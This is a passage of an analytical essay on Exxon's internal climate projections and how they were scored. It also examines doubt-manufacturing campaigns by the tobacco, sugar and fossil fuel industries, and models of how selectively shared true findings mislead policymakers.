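A doubling gives about 3.7 watts per square metre. The implied transient climate response, or iTCR, scales the warming in a projection (ΔT) to that amount of forcing:

iTCR = 3.7 × ΔT/ΔF

The result is the warming that the projection implies by the time carbon dioxide has doubled, whatever its assumptions about fuel use.

In the technical review in the 1982 primer, for example, Exxon's staff started from 337 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 1979 and projected 374 parts per million in 2000, with 0.45 °C of warming since 1979. The forcing is 5.35 × ln(374/337), or 0.557 watts per square metre, so the iTCR is 3.7 × 0.45/0.557, or 3.0 °C. Their figures for 2030, 450 parts per million and 1.25 °C, also give 3.0 °C. The results match because the staff had assumed 3 °C of warming for each doubling, with no delay. Supran and colleagues applied the same principle but fitted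 a trend through all the years instead of using two end points.

They also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its errors with those of a forecast that the temperature will not change at all:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of the no-change forecast)

Suppose a scientist projects warming of 0.25 °C per decade and the world warms by 0.20 °C per decade. The projection is off by 0.05 °C and the no-change forecast by 0.20 °C, so the projection's skill is 75%. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one that does worse than the no-change forecast scores below zero.

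The 1982 projection scored 82% for warming over time but only 37% for iTCR. Its iTCR was 3.0 °C, and the score implies an observed value of about 1.8 °C, so Exxon's staff had overestimated how much warming a given forcing would produce. Their warming per decade was nearly right because they had also underestimated the forcing, probably by counting only carbon dioxide. They called the contribution of gases such as methane "highly speculative", whereas Shell's group expected other gases to add substantially to the warming.

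The overall results were as follows. A projection counts as consistent if its difference from the observations is within the statistical uncertainty.

| | Warming over time | iTCR |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent, out of 16 projections | 10 (63%) | 12 (75%) |
| Consistent, out of 12 separate graphs and tables | 10 (83%) | 9 (75%) |
| Average skill, all 16 projections | 67% | 67% |
| Average skill, the 12 from Exxon's own models | 72% | 75% |
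| Average skill, 18 academic and government projections | 69% | 69% |

The widely quoted range of 63 to 83% comes from these different ways of counting. The 16 projections are not all independent, since six are high, low and central versions of two projections from 1985. A forecast of no change was also not hard to beat for anyone who expected any warming.

The comparison with outside scientists is therefore more informative than the scores. The 18 academic and government projections averaged 0.19 °C of warming per decade, statistically indistinguishable from Exxon's 0.20 °C. Two of the 18 were also among Exxon's 16, but excluding them barely changed the result.

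Black's briefing, the most famous of the documents, contained the least accurate projection. Black was right about the direction and cause of the change, but he overestimated the warming. His projection scored below zero on both measures, meaning that a forecast of no change would have been closer to the temperatures that followed.

### The objection that the knowledge was public

The earliest projection that Exxon's own staff produced dates from 1981 or 1982, and those in the memos of 1977 and 1980 came from outside research. Patrick Parenteau, a law professor, therefore dated the work too early when he told Fortune (2023) that the study was "a stick of dynamite" for lawsuits because the industry's experts had been running sophisticated temperature models since the 1970s. The study also contains good evidence that Exxon was not hiding its science. The best projection in the study, with a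 skill score of 99%, is by Martin Hoffert of New York University and Brian Flannery of Exxon, and the US Department of Energy published it in 1985.

Governments did not depend on Exxon for their information either, so politicians who wanted to act in the 1980s could have done so without seeing oil company memos. American presidents had received official warnings since 1965. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1982) is the record of a hearing on the greenhouse effect that two congressional subcommittees held on 25 March 1982, months before the primer went to Exxon's managers.

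Supran and colleagues accept that much of the research was public. They count the published papers in their results and write of what Exxon predicted "in private and academic circles". They accuse ExxonMobil of working to deny what academic and government scientists were trying to tell the public. Publication doesn't rebut that accusation. It shows that Exxon didn't keep the research secret, but it also makes it harder for the company to claim ignorance, since its own scientists had written some of the papers. Few people who later read ExxonMobil's newspaper advertisements would have seen a technical volume from the Department of Energy.

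They also reach the same conclusions when they use only the 12 projections from models that Exxon's scientists built or ran, which is a good answer to the objection that some of the projections came from outsiders. Those 12 had clearly higher skill scores, on average, than the four from outside. Academics helped with 11 of the 12, so the models were not purely Exxon's work. But who wrote the code matters little for judging what the company believed, because managers who circulate an outside forecast as their own staff's best estimate have accepted it, at least for the time being.

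Their reply on uncertainty is only partly convincing. They calculate that the uncertainty in Exxon's projections was 21% either way, close to the 16% for independent ones, and that it ruled out the possibility of no man-made warming. But the 21% is the uncertainty in the average of the 16 projections, which were made over a quarter of a century. A manager reading the primer in 1982 saw a range of 1.3 to 3.1 °C, about 40% either side of the middle. At the low end, the staff expected some effects on farming and rainfall, good in some regions and bad in others, while at the high end some scientists feared that melting ice would eventually flood coasts.

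But Exxon's scientists were about as unsure as everyone else who had studied the question at the time. The Charney panel's range was wider, and even the low end of Exxon's range meant warming.

### What "Exxon knew" can mean

The campaign slogan "Exxon knew" is true in a limited sense. By the end of 1982, Exxon's scientists had accepted the mainstream forecast and tested a serious objection to it. Black had also briefed the Management Committee, and Glaser had sent the primer to 15 named people as part of a wide circulation among managers. Exxon's scientists and managers therefore knew of the danger before most of the public had accepted it.

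Exxon knew that warming would probably cause harm some decades later. It had made no secret discovery and was not ahead of academic science. The documents do not settle what each senior executive believed. A manager who read the primer in good faith could have concluded that warming was likely, that it might be serious, and that there was time to study it before doing anything expensive. Many government advisers thought much the same. This position was defensible in 1982, although it also served Exxon's commercial interests.

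The slogan is fairer as a judgement on what ExxonMobil said later. Supran and colleagues found ten internal reports and one published paper, from 1979 to 1985, that estimated when man-made warming would become distinguishable from natural variation, with a middle estimate of 2000, give or take five years. In 1995 the IPCC announced that it had detected a human effect on global temperature, and it later repeated this with more confidence. Yet in 2004 ExxonMobil still said that scientific uncertainty limited anyone's ability to determine the human role in recent climate change. A 2017 study by Supran and Oreskes found that most of the company's public communications on the subject promoted doubt.

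Company scientists also estimated how much carbon the world could burn while holding warming below 2 °C. Five of their studies, published between 1982 and 2005, put the amount at 251 to 716 billion tonnes from 2015 to 2100. Recent calculations put it at 442 to 651 billion. Even the highest estimate implied a limit on future sales of oil, gas and coal. Supran and colleagues know of no time when ExxonMobil alerted its investors to that limit.

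Anderson's quotations from the early 1980s are a reasonable defence of what Exxon did at the time, but they do little to defend its statements in 2004, because by then the evidence its scientists had been waiting for had arrived, about when they had predicted.

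## How doubt was paid for and publicised

Cigarette makers organised their public campaign in December 1953, within weeks of the newspaper reports on Wynder and Graham's mice. Fossil fuel companies organised theirs in 1989, the year after the United Nations set up the IPCC. The two campaigns followed roughly the same steps:

1. Competing companies agree on what to say in public.
2. They set up an organisation with a neutral name to say it for them.
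3. They pay for research, or for commentary on research, that does not test the main accusation.
4. They find outside experts to repeat the message, often without disclosing who pays.
5. They advertise the uncertainty and ask for more research before anyone acts.

Cigarette makers put hundreds of millions of dollars into sponsored research. Fossil fuel companies relied more on advertising and think tanks.

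### The Plaza Hotel meeting and the Frank Statement

In mid-December 1953, Paul Hahn, president of the American Tobacco Company, brought together the heads of every major US cigarette company but one at the Plaza Hotel in New York. According to PBS's *A Council of War*, the executives wanted an entirely "pro cigarette" campaign and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton to run it. In a memo of 24 December, the firm called the link with cancer "a serious problem of public relations" and regretted that nobody could "stop people from being interested in their health".

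Braun and colleagues recount that John Hill, the head of the firm, persuaded the executives that it was better to support science than to shun it. Attacking the doctors would have made the industry look self-interested, whereas paying for research would make it look responsible and let it call the question open for as long as the research continued. *Inventing conflicts of interest* (Brandt, 2012) argues that the programme depended on giving academic scientists a financial tie to the industry.

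On 4 January 1954 the companies announced their plan in a full-page newspaper advertisement, *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*. Fourteen tobacco companies and trade associations sponsored it, and it ran in 448 newspapers with an estimated 43 million readers. UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Jan. 4, 1954 : TIRC Announced* reproduces the text. The sponsors acknowledged that doctors "of professional standing" had done the mouse experiments, but said that other eminent scientists questioned what the results meant. They said that research pointed to many possible causes of lung cancer, that authorities disagreed on the cause, and that there was no proof that cigarettes were one of them. They added, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health."

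They then promised that a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee would pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". A scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" would lead the research, with an advisory board of scientists who had no interest in the cigarette business.

Some of the advertisement was defensible in January 1954. Gladys Kessler, the federal judge who later ruled against the companies in a racketeering case, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), found that scientists reached no consensus on smoking and disease until 1964, so the statement that the authorities disagreed was roughly true. But she also found that in the 1950s the companies began falsely denying a link that their own documents recognised. The advertisement's weakest sentence is about what the sponsors believed. R.J. Reynolds had received Claude Teague's unfavourable survey eleven months earlier,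 although one chemist's view does not establish what the executives thought. The promise of research is easier to check, because the committee operated for more than forty years.

### Who chose the research

According to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, Hill & Knowlton ran the committee for the companies, and the committee moved into the Empire State Building, one floor below the firm. The committee handled publicity as well as grants. In July 1957, for example, it issued a press release claiming that scientists had "generally concluded" that benzpyrene, a carcinogen in cigarette smoke, could not cause cancer in smokers. In 1958 its members founded the Tobacco Institute to take over much of the publicity. The committee became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964.

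Outside scientists on an advisory board evaluated applications for ordinary grants. Harmon McAllister, the council's scientific director from 1991, described this process in *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*, his written testimony for the defence before Kessler. He said he used the board's advice to decide which projects to fund and how much to give them. He was a biochemist who had never worked for a cigarette company. But he joined the council only in 1983, so his account of its first three decades relied on its files and on what older colleagues told him.

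In the findings it proposed to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2003) called the council a front and its advisory board a smokescreen. Both this conclusion and McAllister's account of the procedure could be correct, because a board can rank applications honestly within a programme that avoids the question of whether smoking causes disease. In 1959 the first scientific director, Clarence Little, listed the committee's research areas as heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones, nervous strain and environmental factors, without naming tobacco.

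Insiders judged that little of the research bore on whether smoking causes disease, though they gave no percentage. In 1958 someone at the cigarette maker Liggett & Myers wrote that the board was supporting projects "almost without exception" unrelated to smoking and lung cancer. Liggett had declined to join the original scheme, so it had a reason to criticise it. A 1963 paper from Covington & Burling, a law firm that worked for the industry, is harder to discount. It described most of the research as diffuse, basic and "not designed to specifically test the anti-cigarette theory".

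The grants did not generally buy the recipients' opinions. For *What Scientists Funded by the Tobacco Industry Believe about the Hazards of Cigarette Smoking* (1991), Cummings and colleagues surveyed researchers funded by the council. More than 90% of those who replied thought that smoking was addictive and caused serious, often fatal diseases. The companies could still use these scientists' work in publicity because they advertised the amount they spent, which they put at over $300 million in about forty years.

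### Special projects and the lawyers

When the companies wanted particular results, they instead used what the council called special projects, which were devised and directed by committees of industry representatives, including lawyers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the committees chose scientists who had already shown they were willing and able to produce useful evidence or testimony. In November 1965, for instance, Alvan Feinstein of the Yale School of Medicine asked Edwin Jacob, a lawyer for the council, for money to study data indicating that cancers were clinically no worse in smokers than in non-smokers.

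Lawyers also administered "special accounts", which paid researchers to appear as expert witnesses and to present the industry's case to legislators and regulators. Parts of Kessler's opinion cover three of these numbered accounts and what she called "witness development". She found that the companies had carried out a scheme to defraud in most of the areas the government alleged.

Lawyers ordinarily find expert witnesses for companies, but the Frank Statement had promised disinterested research. A reader of a favourable study could not easily tell whether the advisory board had picked it on merit or a lawyer had commissioned it with a trial in mind.

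### "Doubt is our product"

The best-known description of the strategy is in *Smoking and Health Proposal*, a 1969 Brown & Williamson document that proposed an advertising campaign and stated, "Doubt is our product". It called doubt the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and the means of "establishing a controversy".

People usually quote these words as a confession that the company was spreading doubt about something it knew to be true, but the rest of the document is less clear. The author wrote that people within the business recognised a controversy, whereas the public had already concluded that cigarettes were in some way harmful. The author argued that a public controversy would let the company present "the real facts". Someone who sincerely thought the public had been misled could have written this.

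But the 1969 proposal also conceded that doubt was the most the company could offer, since it had no information to support a claim that cigarettes were good for health. Six years earlier Addison Yeaman, the company's general counsel, privately expected research to go against cigarettes. The proposal is therefore good evidence of a method, but it is evidence of bad faith only when combined with papers like Yeaman's. Because it only proposed a campaign, it is also weaker evidence of company policy than the grants and press releases the industry paid for.

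### Secondhand smoke

Evidence that smoke harmed other people threatened the companies in a new way, because they had defended smoking as the smoker's own choice. In 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama reported that non-smoking women married to heavy smokers had higher rates of lung cancer. According to the European Environment Agency, the industry had already begun trying to influence research on secondhand smoke in the 1970s, repeating its campaign of the 1950s.

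By then the companies were also using a wider range of experts. *From the tobacco industry's uses of science for public relations purposes* describes how they secretly funded social scientists and others to argue that smoking had benefits and to question its social costs.

Philip Morris took the approach abroad. *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship* (MacKenzie and Collin, 2008) quotes its plan for regional teams of "independent" experts, under a coordinating scientist and American lawyers, who would review the literature or do research to "keep the controversy alive". Under the Whitecoat Project, the company recruited academics to help resist and repeal smoking restrictions, without publicising its connection to them. It particularly valued toxicologists, who could say with authority that the evidence was inconclusive. In Asia, its consultants stressed humidity, incense and indoor coal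 stoves, which made tobacco smoke look like a minor part of a bigger problem. These do make indoor air worse, so the consultants could mislead without making false claims about them.

MacKenzie and Collin studied one case using 163 company documents. From 1991 Roger Walk, a Philip Morris toxicologist, cultivated ties with the Chulabhorn Research Institute in Bangkok, which a Thai princess heads. He advised it on an inhalation laboratory, joined its external advisory board and accepted an invitation to teach. In 1993 he reported that the institute's main coordinator knew of his laboratories' connection with Philip Morris but that the other scientists probably did not. The documents are good evidence that Philip Morris gained access to the institute and partly concealed its involvement, but weaker evidence that this changed Thai research, since they are largely Walk's reports to his employer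 of his own success. MacKenzie and Collin interviewed nobody in Thailand because criticism involving the royal family is so sensitive there.

### The sugar industry's earlier research foundation

American sugar producers sponsored research in this way before tobacco companies did. They founded the Sugar Research Foundation in 1943, eleven years before the tobacco committee began work. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) quotes the foundation's 1950 annual report, in which the foundation described its aim in dental research as controlling tooth decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake". In 1954 the tobacco committee hired Robert Hockett, the foundation's first scientific director, as its associate scientific director.

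The sugar producers did not deny that sugar damaged teeth. They paid for work on other remedies, such as a vaccine against decay and enzymes to break up plaque. They also influenced public research. In 1969 the industry sent its suggested priorities to the US National Institute of Dental Research, which was planning a national programme against tooth decay. Two years later, the institute's call for proposals described its priorities in 274 lines, 110 of them copied or closely paraphrased from the industry's report. The institute left out a proposed method for ranking foods by how much decay they caused.

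Most of this evidence dates from after the Frank Statement, so it cannot show where the cigarette makers got their ideas. The 1950 report and Hockett's move are earlier and more relevant. Kearns and colleagues write that Hockett was in a position to help the tobacco industry learn from the sugar industry, but they cite no paper in which he passed on a tactic. Neurath (2025), in *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity*, traces sugar-funded dental research back to 1930 and is more confident that tobacco adopted sugar's methods. That article also argues against fluoridated water, which is a reason to read it more cautiously. The two industries clearly shared a senior scientist and a form of organisation, but Hill & Knowlton's part in the Plaza Hotel plan is much better documented than anything the tobacco industry learned from sugar.

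### The Global Climate Coalition

In August 1988 Joseph Carlson, a public affairs manager at Exxon, drafted a position on the greenhouse effect in which he recommended that the company "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions". The uncertainty was real, as Exxon's own range of estimates had shown in 1982, but Carlson advised giving it more prominence than what scientists agreed on.

The next year, oil, coal, car and power companies and their trade associations formed the Global Climate Coalition. Its members included Exxon, Shell, BP, Texaco and the API. Through the early 1990s it told politicians and journalists in a briefing paper that the role of greenhouse gases in climate change was "not well understood".

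In 1991 a group of coal and power companies, under the name Information Council on the Environment, tested newspaper and radio advertisements in a few small American cities. The aim in their strategy paper was to reposition global warming "as theory (rather than fact)". In one advertisement, they asked why Minneapolis was getting colder if the Earth was getting warmer. The campaign collapsed after its planning papers reached the press.

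The coalition had a scientific committee, led by Leonard Bernstein, a chemical engineer at Mobil. In December 1995 the committee circulated a draft called *Predicting Future Climate Change: A Primer*. The primer said that the scientific basis for the greenhouse effect, and for a potential human impact on climate, was "well established and cannot be denied". It also reviewed the main contrarian theories, such as that changes in the sun explained the warming, and concluded that they did not offer convincing arguments against the conventional account.

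The committee dropped the section on the contrarians at the request of the coalition's managers. The New York Times reported this in 2009, after the papers emerged in a lawsuit over car emissions. William O'Keefe, a former leader of the coalition, told the newspaper that the leadership had not known of a gap between the coalition's public campaign and its advisers' views.

The coalition's experts also wrote in the draft that nobody could yet accurately predict the size, timing or impact of climate change. That was more cautious than the IPCC's position but still arguable, and the draft does not show that they privately expected disaster. The deletion is more damaging than anything in the text. The coalition had considered whether the contrarians were right, received a clear answer from its own experts, and removed it. That fits the definition of manufactured doubt because it hid which side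 the evidence supported.

In 1996 the coalition accused Benjamin Santer, the lead author of an IPCC chapter, of improperly removing statements of uncertainty from it. Santer had revised the chapter after a meeting in Madrid in response to comments from governments and reviewers, and the IPCC's officers said he had followed its rules.

The campaign against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that required rich countries to cut their emissions, relied less on doubt about the science. That autumn the coalition and other industry groups backed a $13 million advertising campaign with the slogan "It's not global and it won't work". The advertisements attacked the treaty for exempting countries such as China and India and warned Americans about higher fuel prices. The treaty did exempt those countries and its cost was a fair subject for debate, so much of this was ordinary political advertising,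 though some of its sponsors were also spreading doubt about the science.

BP left the coalition in 1997, and Shell, Ford and several others followed over the next three years. It closed in 2002.

### The 1998 plan and the think tanks

In April 1998 Joe Walker of the API circulated the *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan*. About a dozen people had worked on it, including staff from Exxon, Chevron, the power company Southern and several think tanks. They defined victory as a situation in which average citizens would "understand" uncertainties in climate science, the uncertainties would be part of conventional wisdom, and people who promoted Kyoto on the basis of the existing science would seem out of touch with reality.

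To achieve this, they proposed recruiting five independent scientists and training them for media work, preferably ones without a long history in the climate debate. They also proposed a multimillion-dollar data centre to supply journalists and politicians with material. Schoolteachers would be given information that would "begin to erect a barrier" against measures like Kyoto.

Someone leaked the plan to The New York Times within weeks, and the API called it tentative, so it is better evidence of what the participants wanted than of what they did. Explaining uncertainty to the public is not dishonest, and a planner who sincerely thought that reporters were exaggerating could have supported much of the document. But the planners decided what the public should conclude before they chose the scientists who would say it.

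Companies were already paying organisations that did similar work. In *Smoke, Mirrors & Hot Air* (2007), the Union of Concerned Scientists, an environmental and arms control group, counted nearly $16 million that ExxonMobil gave to 43 organisations between 1998 and 2005. One of them, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, ran television advertisements in 2006 saying that some people call carbon dioxide pollution but "we call it life". ExxonMobil later stopped funding several such groups, saying their positions on climate change could divert attention from the real discussion.

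At about this time, a public relations firm helping the tobacco industry wanted to circulate a report by Jane Gravelle, a government economist who had argued that smokers imposed no net healthcare costs on the state. According to Burton, the firm advised that "Industry may not be the best carrier of this message" and suggested "think tank allies and legal scholars" instead.

The size of the climate effort is hard to measure. *Institutionalizing delay* (Brulle, 2014) identified 91 American organisations that opposed action on climate change and put their combined income at over $900 million a year. Many of them also worked on taxes, health care and other subjects, so newspapers were wrong when they sometimes reported this figure as the amount spent on denial. *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (Farrell, 2016) compared what 164 organisations wrote over twenty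 years and found that those with corporate funding were more likely to produce polarising material. Companies may simply have funded groups that already agreed with them, but that would still have given those groups a larger audience.

### Mobil's advertorials and the 2017 content analysis

From 1970, Mobil bought space beside the opinion columns of The New York Times for advertorials, which are paid advertisements written in the style of an editorial. Most were about energy policy, and many had nothing to do with climate. In October 1997, shortly before the Kyoto conference, Mobil used one to argue that climate science was too uncertain to justify a plan that could throw economies into turmoil.

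ExxonMobil continued the series after the merger. *Unsettled Science*, published in March 2000, used a graph of sea surface temperatures in the Sargasso Sea over the past 3,000 years, which made recent warming look unremarkable. The data were genuine, but they came from only one part of the Atlantic. Lloyd Keigwin, the oceanographer who produced them, objected to the use of his work.

After journalists accused ExxonMobil in 2015 of misleading the public, the company published a list of its research and invited people to read the documents and make up their own minds. Supran and Oreskes did so in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (2017), which examined 187 documents from 1977 to 2014, including internal papers, peer-reviewed publications and 36 advertorials. They recorded whether each document acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people, expressed doubt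 about this, did both or took no position, allowing for doubt that was reasonable at the time.

Among the ExxonMobil documents that took a position, 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal papers acknowledged human-caused climate change. Only 12% of the advertorials did, and 81% expressed doubt. Supran and Oreskes concluded that the company had contributed to climate science in little-read journals while promoting doubt in a newspaper with millions of readers.

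ExxonMobil commissioned a critique from Kimberly Neuendorf, who had written a standard guide to content analysis, and in 2020 Vijay Swarup, one of its research executives, published a comment in the journal that had carried the study. The company's main objections were these:

- **Sampling.** Supran and Oreskes had taken the advertorials from a collection that Greenpeace had compiled, not from a systematic search.
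- **Two companies.** Exxon and Mobil were competitors until late 1999. The advertorials before then were all Mobil's, while most of the internal papers and early research were Exxon's.
- **Coding.** Supran and Oreskes had classified the documents themselves, although they had already criticised the company in public.

The objection about the two companies is serious. If Exxon's scientists accept the evidence and Mobil's advertising department disputes it, neither company has necessarily contradicted itself.

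Supran and Oreskes published a reply and an expanded analysis in the same year. They added advertorials they had not known about in 2017 and found that the advertorials from 1989 to 2004 still overwhelmingly expressed doubt, by a statistically significant margin. They also showed that Mobil had taken part in mainstream climate research before the merger. Bernstein's draft for the Global Climate Coalition supports this, since a Mobil employee had led the committee that found the contrarian theories unconvincing nearly two years before Mobil's 1997 advertorial. Exxon had also promoted doubt under its own name. In October 1997 its chairman, Lee Raymond, told an oil conference in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than it had been twenty years earlier. The advertorials published after the merger, such as *Unsettled Science*, came from a single company.

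This answers the objection about the two companies and most of the one about sampling. The coding objection still has some force, because deciding whether a sentence expresses doubt takes judgement, and independent coders would have been more persuasive. But the documents are public, so ExxonMobil could have paid for a blind recoding, and the gap between 80% and 12% is too wide for a few disputed classifications to explain. The percentages are a weaker guide to how much doubt readers absorbed, because an advertorial with one paragraph of doubt counts the same as one devoted entirely to it.

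### How far the two industries shared a playbook

*Social Studies of Science and denialism* repeats the common claim that the tobacco industry wrote a playbook that other industries later adopted. Several people worked on both tobacco and climate change. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, began advising R.J. Reynolds on a $45 million medical research programme in 1979. He later chaired the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that disputed climate science, and in 1996 he attacked Santer's IPCC chapter in The Wall Street Journal. Fred Singer, another physicist and a prominent climate sceptic, worked on a 1994 report that the Tobacco Institute helped to fund, which disputed the US Environmental Protection Agency's findings on secondhand smoke.

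The best-documented link between the tobacco and fossil fuel campaigns is The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which the public relations firm APCO set up for Philip Morris in 1993 to discredit the Environmental Protection Agency's findings on secondhand smoke. *Constructing "Sound Science" and "Good Epidemiology"* (Ong and Glantz, 2001) describes it as a front group. The coalition also took up other environmental subjects, including global warming, so that it would not look like a defender of cigarettes. Steven Milloy, who was running it by 1998, belonged to the team that developed the American Petroleum Institute's plan that year.

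The claim is weaker as an explanation of where the oil industry got its methods. Californian oil companies formed a committee on smog research in 1946, seven years before the Plaza Hotel meeting, and Hill & Knowlton worked for both oil companies and cigarette makers in the 1950s. Mobil had been running advertorials for almost two decades before it used them to question climate science. The European Environment Agency writes only that other corporate groups "appear to use similar tactics". Similar tactics alone do not show copying, because companies that face similar accusations and hire from the same small group of public relations firms could arrive at similar campaigns independently.

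The people in these campaigns also had different motives. In *Merchants of Doubt*, Oreskes and Conway (2010) argue that Seitz, Singer and a few other physicists were defending free markets against what they saw as creeping government control. If so, they may have believed much of what they said, and industry money mainly gave them a larger audience.

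## Why selected true findings can mislead careful readers

Much of the material in the tobacco and climate campaigns was accurate, including the Sargasso Sea temperatures in ExxonMobil's advertorial. Philosophers and economists have built mathematical models to work out when true claims can mislead a reader who reasons well.

The best-known model of how selected true findings can mislead is in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018), which covers two tactics. In selective sharing, a company publicises only the genuine, independent findings that suit it. The tobacco industry's research committee did this in 1954, when it sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable research. In biased production, a company pays for many studies and publishes only the ones that suit it.

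### How the model works

Scientists in the model compare two options. Option A is familiar and succeeds half the time. Option B is new and slightly better, with a success rate of 0.5 + ε, where ε is small. The scientists know that B's success rate is either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε, but not which. A and B could be an old and a new medical treatment. In the tobacco case, A would be carrying on as before and B would be acting on the evidence against cigarettes.

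The simulation then runs in rounds:

1. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. Those who think B is probably better try it n times. The others stay with A, which teaches them nothing about B.
2. The scientists share their results with the colleagues they are connected to, and all of them update their beliefs.
3. Policymakers run no experiments. They start out sceptical, giving B less than a 50% chance of being better, and update on the results of the scientists they listen to.
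4. A propagandist looks through all the scientists' results and passes on to every policymaker only those in which B failed more often than it succeeded.
5. The rounds continue until every scientist is more than 99% sure that B is better, or all of them have given up on it.

Nobody in the model fakes a result, and the propagandist has no influence on the scientists.

Everyone updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds: a belief of 25% is odds of 1 to 3. Suppose a study of n trials has s successes. If B is better, the probability of that particular run of results is (0.5 + ε)^s × (0.5 − ε)^(n−s). If B is worse, the two success rates change places. Dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio, the number by which a reader should multiply the odds that B is better:

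likelihood ratio = ((0.5 + ε)/(0.5 − ε))^(2s−n)

The exponent, 2s − n, is the number of successes minus the number of failures. With ε = 0.05, a study with seven successes in ten trials has a ratio of (0.55/0.45)^4, or about 2.2, and raises a policymaker's belief from 25% to 43%. A study with four successes in ten has a ratio of about 0.67 and lowers the belief from 25% to 18%. Both updates are correct given what the policymaker has seen.

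### A worked example

Suppose that 20 scientists each run one ten-trial study of B per round, again with ε = 0.05. Chance alone will make 26% of these studies point the wrong way. In an average round, about ten studies favour B, five are tied and five count against it. The propagandist passes on only the studies that count against B.

Likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. Each success beyond the number of failures adds ln(0.55/0.45), about 0.2, to the log odds, and each excess failure subtracts the same amount. A step here means a change of this size. An average study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, so each scientist a policymaker hears from directly moves the policymaker up one step on average. The propagandist's studies average about three more failures than successes, and together they move the policymaker down 15.8 steps per round. To offset this, the policymaker has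 to hear from 16 of the 20 scientists.

A policymaker who listens to ten of them, which is diligent by ordinary standards, loses almost six steps per round. Someone whose belief starts at 25% would fall to about 9% after one average round and below 0.1% after five. Meanwhile, the scientists, who see results the propagandist hasn't selected, are becoming sure of the opposite.

Larger studies change this quickly:

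| Trials in each study | Studies that point the wrong way | Scientists, out of 20, that a policymaker must hear to offset the propagandist |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 16 |
| 100 | 13% | 2 |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 1 |

The number of scientists falls from 16 to two because an average honest study, now with 100 trials, is worth ten steps instead of one. The propagandist still pushes the policymaker back by about 16 steps per round. Although the share of misleading studies halves, those that remain are larger and more persuasive.

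Weatherall and colleagues ran the model about 1,000 times for each combination of settings, such as 20 scientists, ten trials per study and ε = 0.05. Policymakers' beliefs lagged only slightly behind the scientists' when there was no propagandist. Adding one usually convinced policymakers that the worse option was better. This effect was weaker when policymakers listened to more scientists, and also when ε was larger, because a larger ε meant that fewer studies favored the worse option by chance.

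Adding scientists to the field did not generally help. If the field grows from 20 scientists to 40 but a policymaker still listens to only ten, the propagandist has twice as many misleading studies to choose from, while the policymaker hears about the same number of honest studies as before.

Some of the propagandist's power comes from repetition, because a policymaker can hear an unfavourable result from the scientist who found it and then count it again when the propagandist sends it. Weatherall and colleagues defend this double counting as realistic, since people do give more weight to evidence they meet repeatedly. When they ran the simulations without it, the propagandist was weaker but the patterns were similar. In the worked example, a policymaker who recognised every repeat would need to hear from nine scientists instead of 16.

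### Many small studies mislead best

In biased production, the propagandist uses a research budget to run the same honest experiments as everyone else, but publishes only the unfavourable results. The propagandist's best plan is to split the budget among the smallest possible studies.

A propagandist has a budget of 50 trials, with ε = 0.05 as before. If the propagandist runs them as one study, it will usually favour B and go unpublished. On average, one honest ten-trial study cancels the damage in that case. Cancelling five studies of ten trials takes about four honest studies. Cancelling fifty studies of a single trial takes more than 22, because the propagandist can publish every failure and hide every success. Few journals would publish a study of one patient, so the propagandist does best with the smallest studies that reviewers will accept.

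More independent scientists always help against biased production, because the propagandist does not use their findings. This is partly why Weatherall and colleagues think selective sharing is often the better tactic for a company, especially when many scientists are working on a hard problem with small studies. Selective sharing also costs less, and readers cannot dismiss the findings as company research.

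Based on this arithmetic, they recommend that universities give scientists more credit for one large study than for several small ones, even if the large one finds nothing, and that funders pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones.

### Balanced reporting

A journalist can mislead policymakers in a similar way without meaning to. From 1949 to 1987, the US Federal Communications Commission's Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to present controversial topics in a balanced way, which in practice meant giving each side roughly equal time. The historians Oreskes and Conway argue that tobacco companies used the policy to insist on coverage of research that favoured them.

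Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who was the policymakers' only source. Each round, the journalist reported one randomly chosen study in favour of B and one against it. If one side had no supporting study that round, the journalist reused an old one. Policymakers' beliefs were never more accurate under this balanced reporting than when the journalist reported two random studies or all of them, and they were often much less accurate.

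The policymakers still moved towards the truth, because studies that favour the better option tend to do so by a wider margin than studies that favour the worse one. In the worked example, the average favourable study has about 3.6 more successes than failures, and the average unfavourable one has about three more failures than successes. A balanced pair therefore adds a net of only about half a success on average, whereas two randomly chosen studies add two, so a policymaker shown balanced pairs learns about four times more slowly.

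*The Best Paper You'll Read Today* (Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall, 2023) models journalism in more detail. Readers in the model estimate a quantity, such as the strength of hurricanes, instead of choosing between two options. The journalist judges balance relative to the value society currently regards as neutral. If that value is wrong, the mistake distorts the news, which then helps to sustain the mistake. When some readers also had confirmation bias, meaning they tended to accept evidence that fit their beliefs and reject the rest, balanced reporting could polarise readers even though every event the journalist reported was real.

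*Special Interests and the Media* (Shapiro, 2016) offers one explanation for why competent journalists might report special interests' claims alongside the facts even when they understand the science. In its model, the journalist knows the truth but wants a reputation for not taking sides. Voters can remain uninformed as a result, though they learn more if the journalist discloses a partisan leaning.

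### Slow consensus

In the worked example, a long scientific debate does harm when policymakers lose more steps to the propagandist in each round than they gain from scientists, because every extra round then moves them further from the truth. If they gain more than they lose, extra rounds bring them closer to it.

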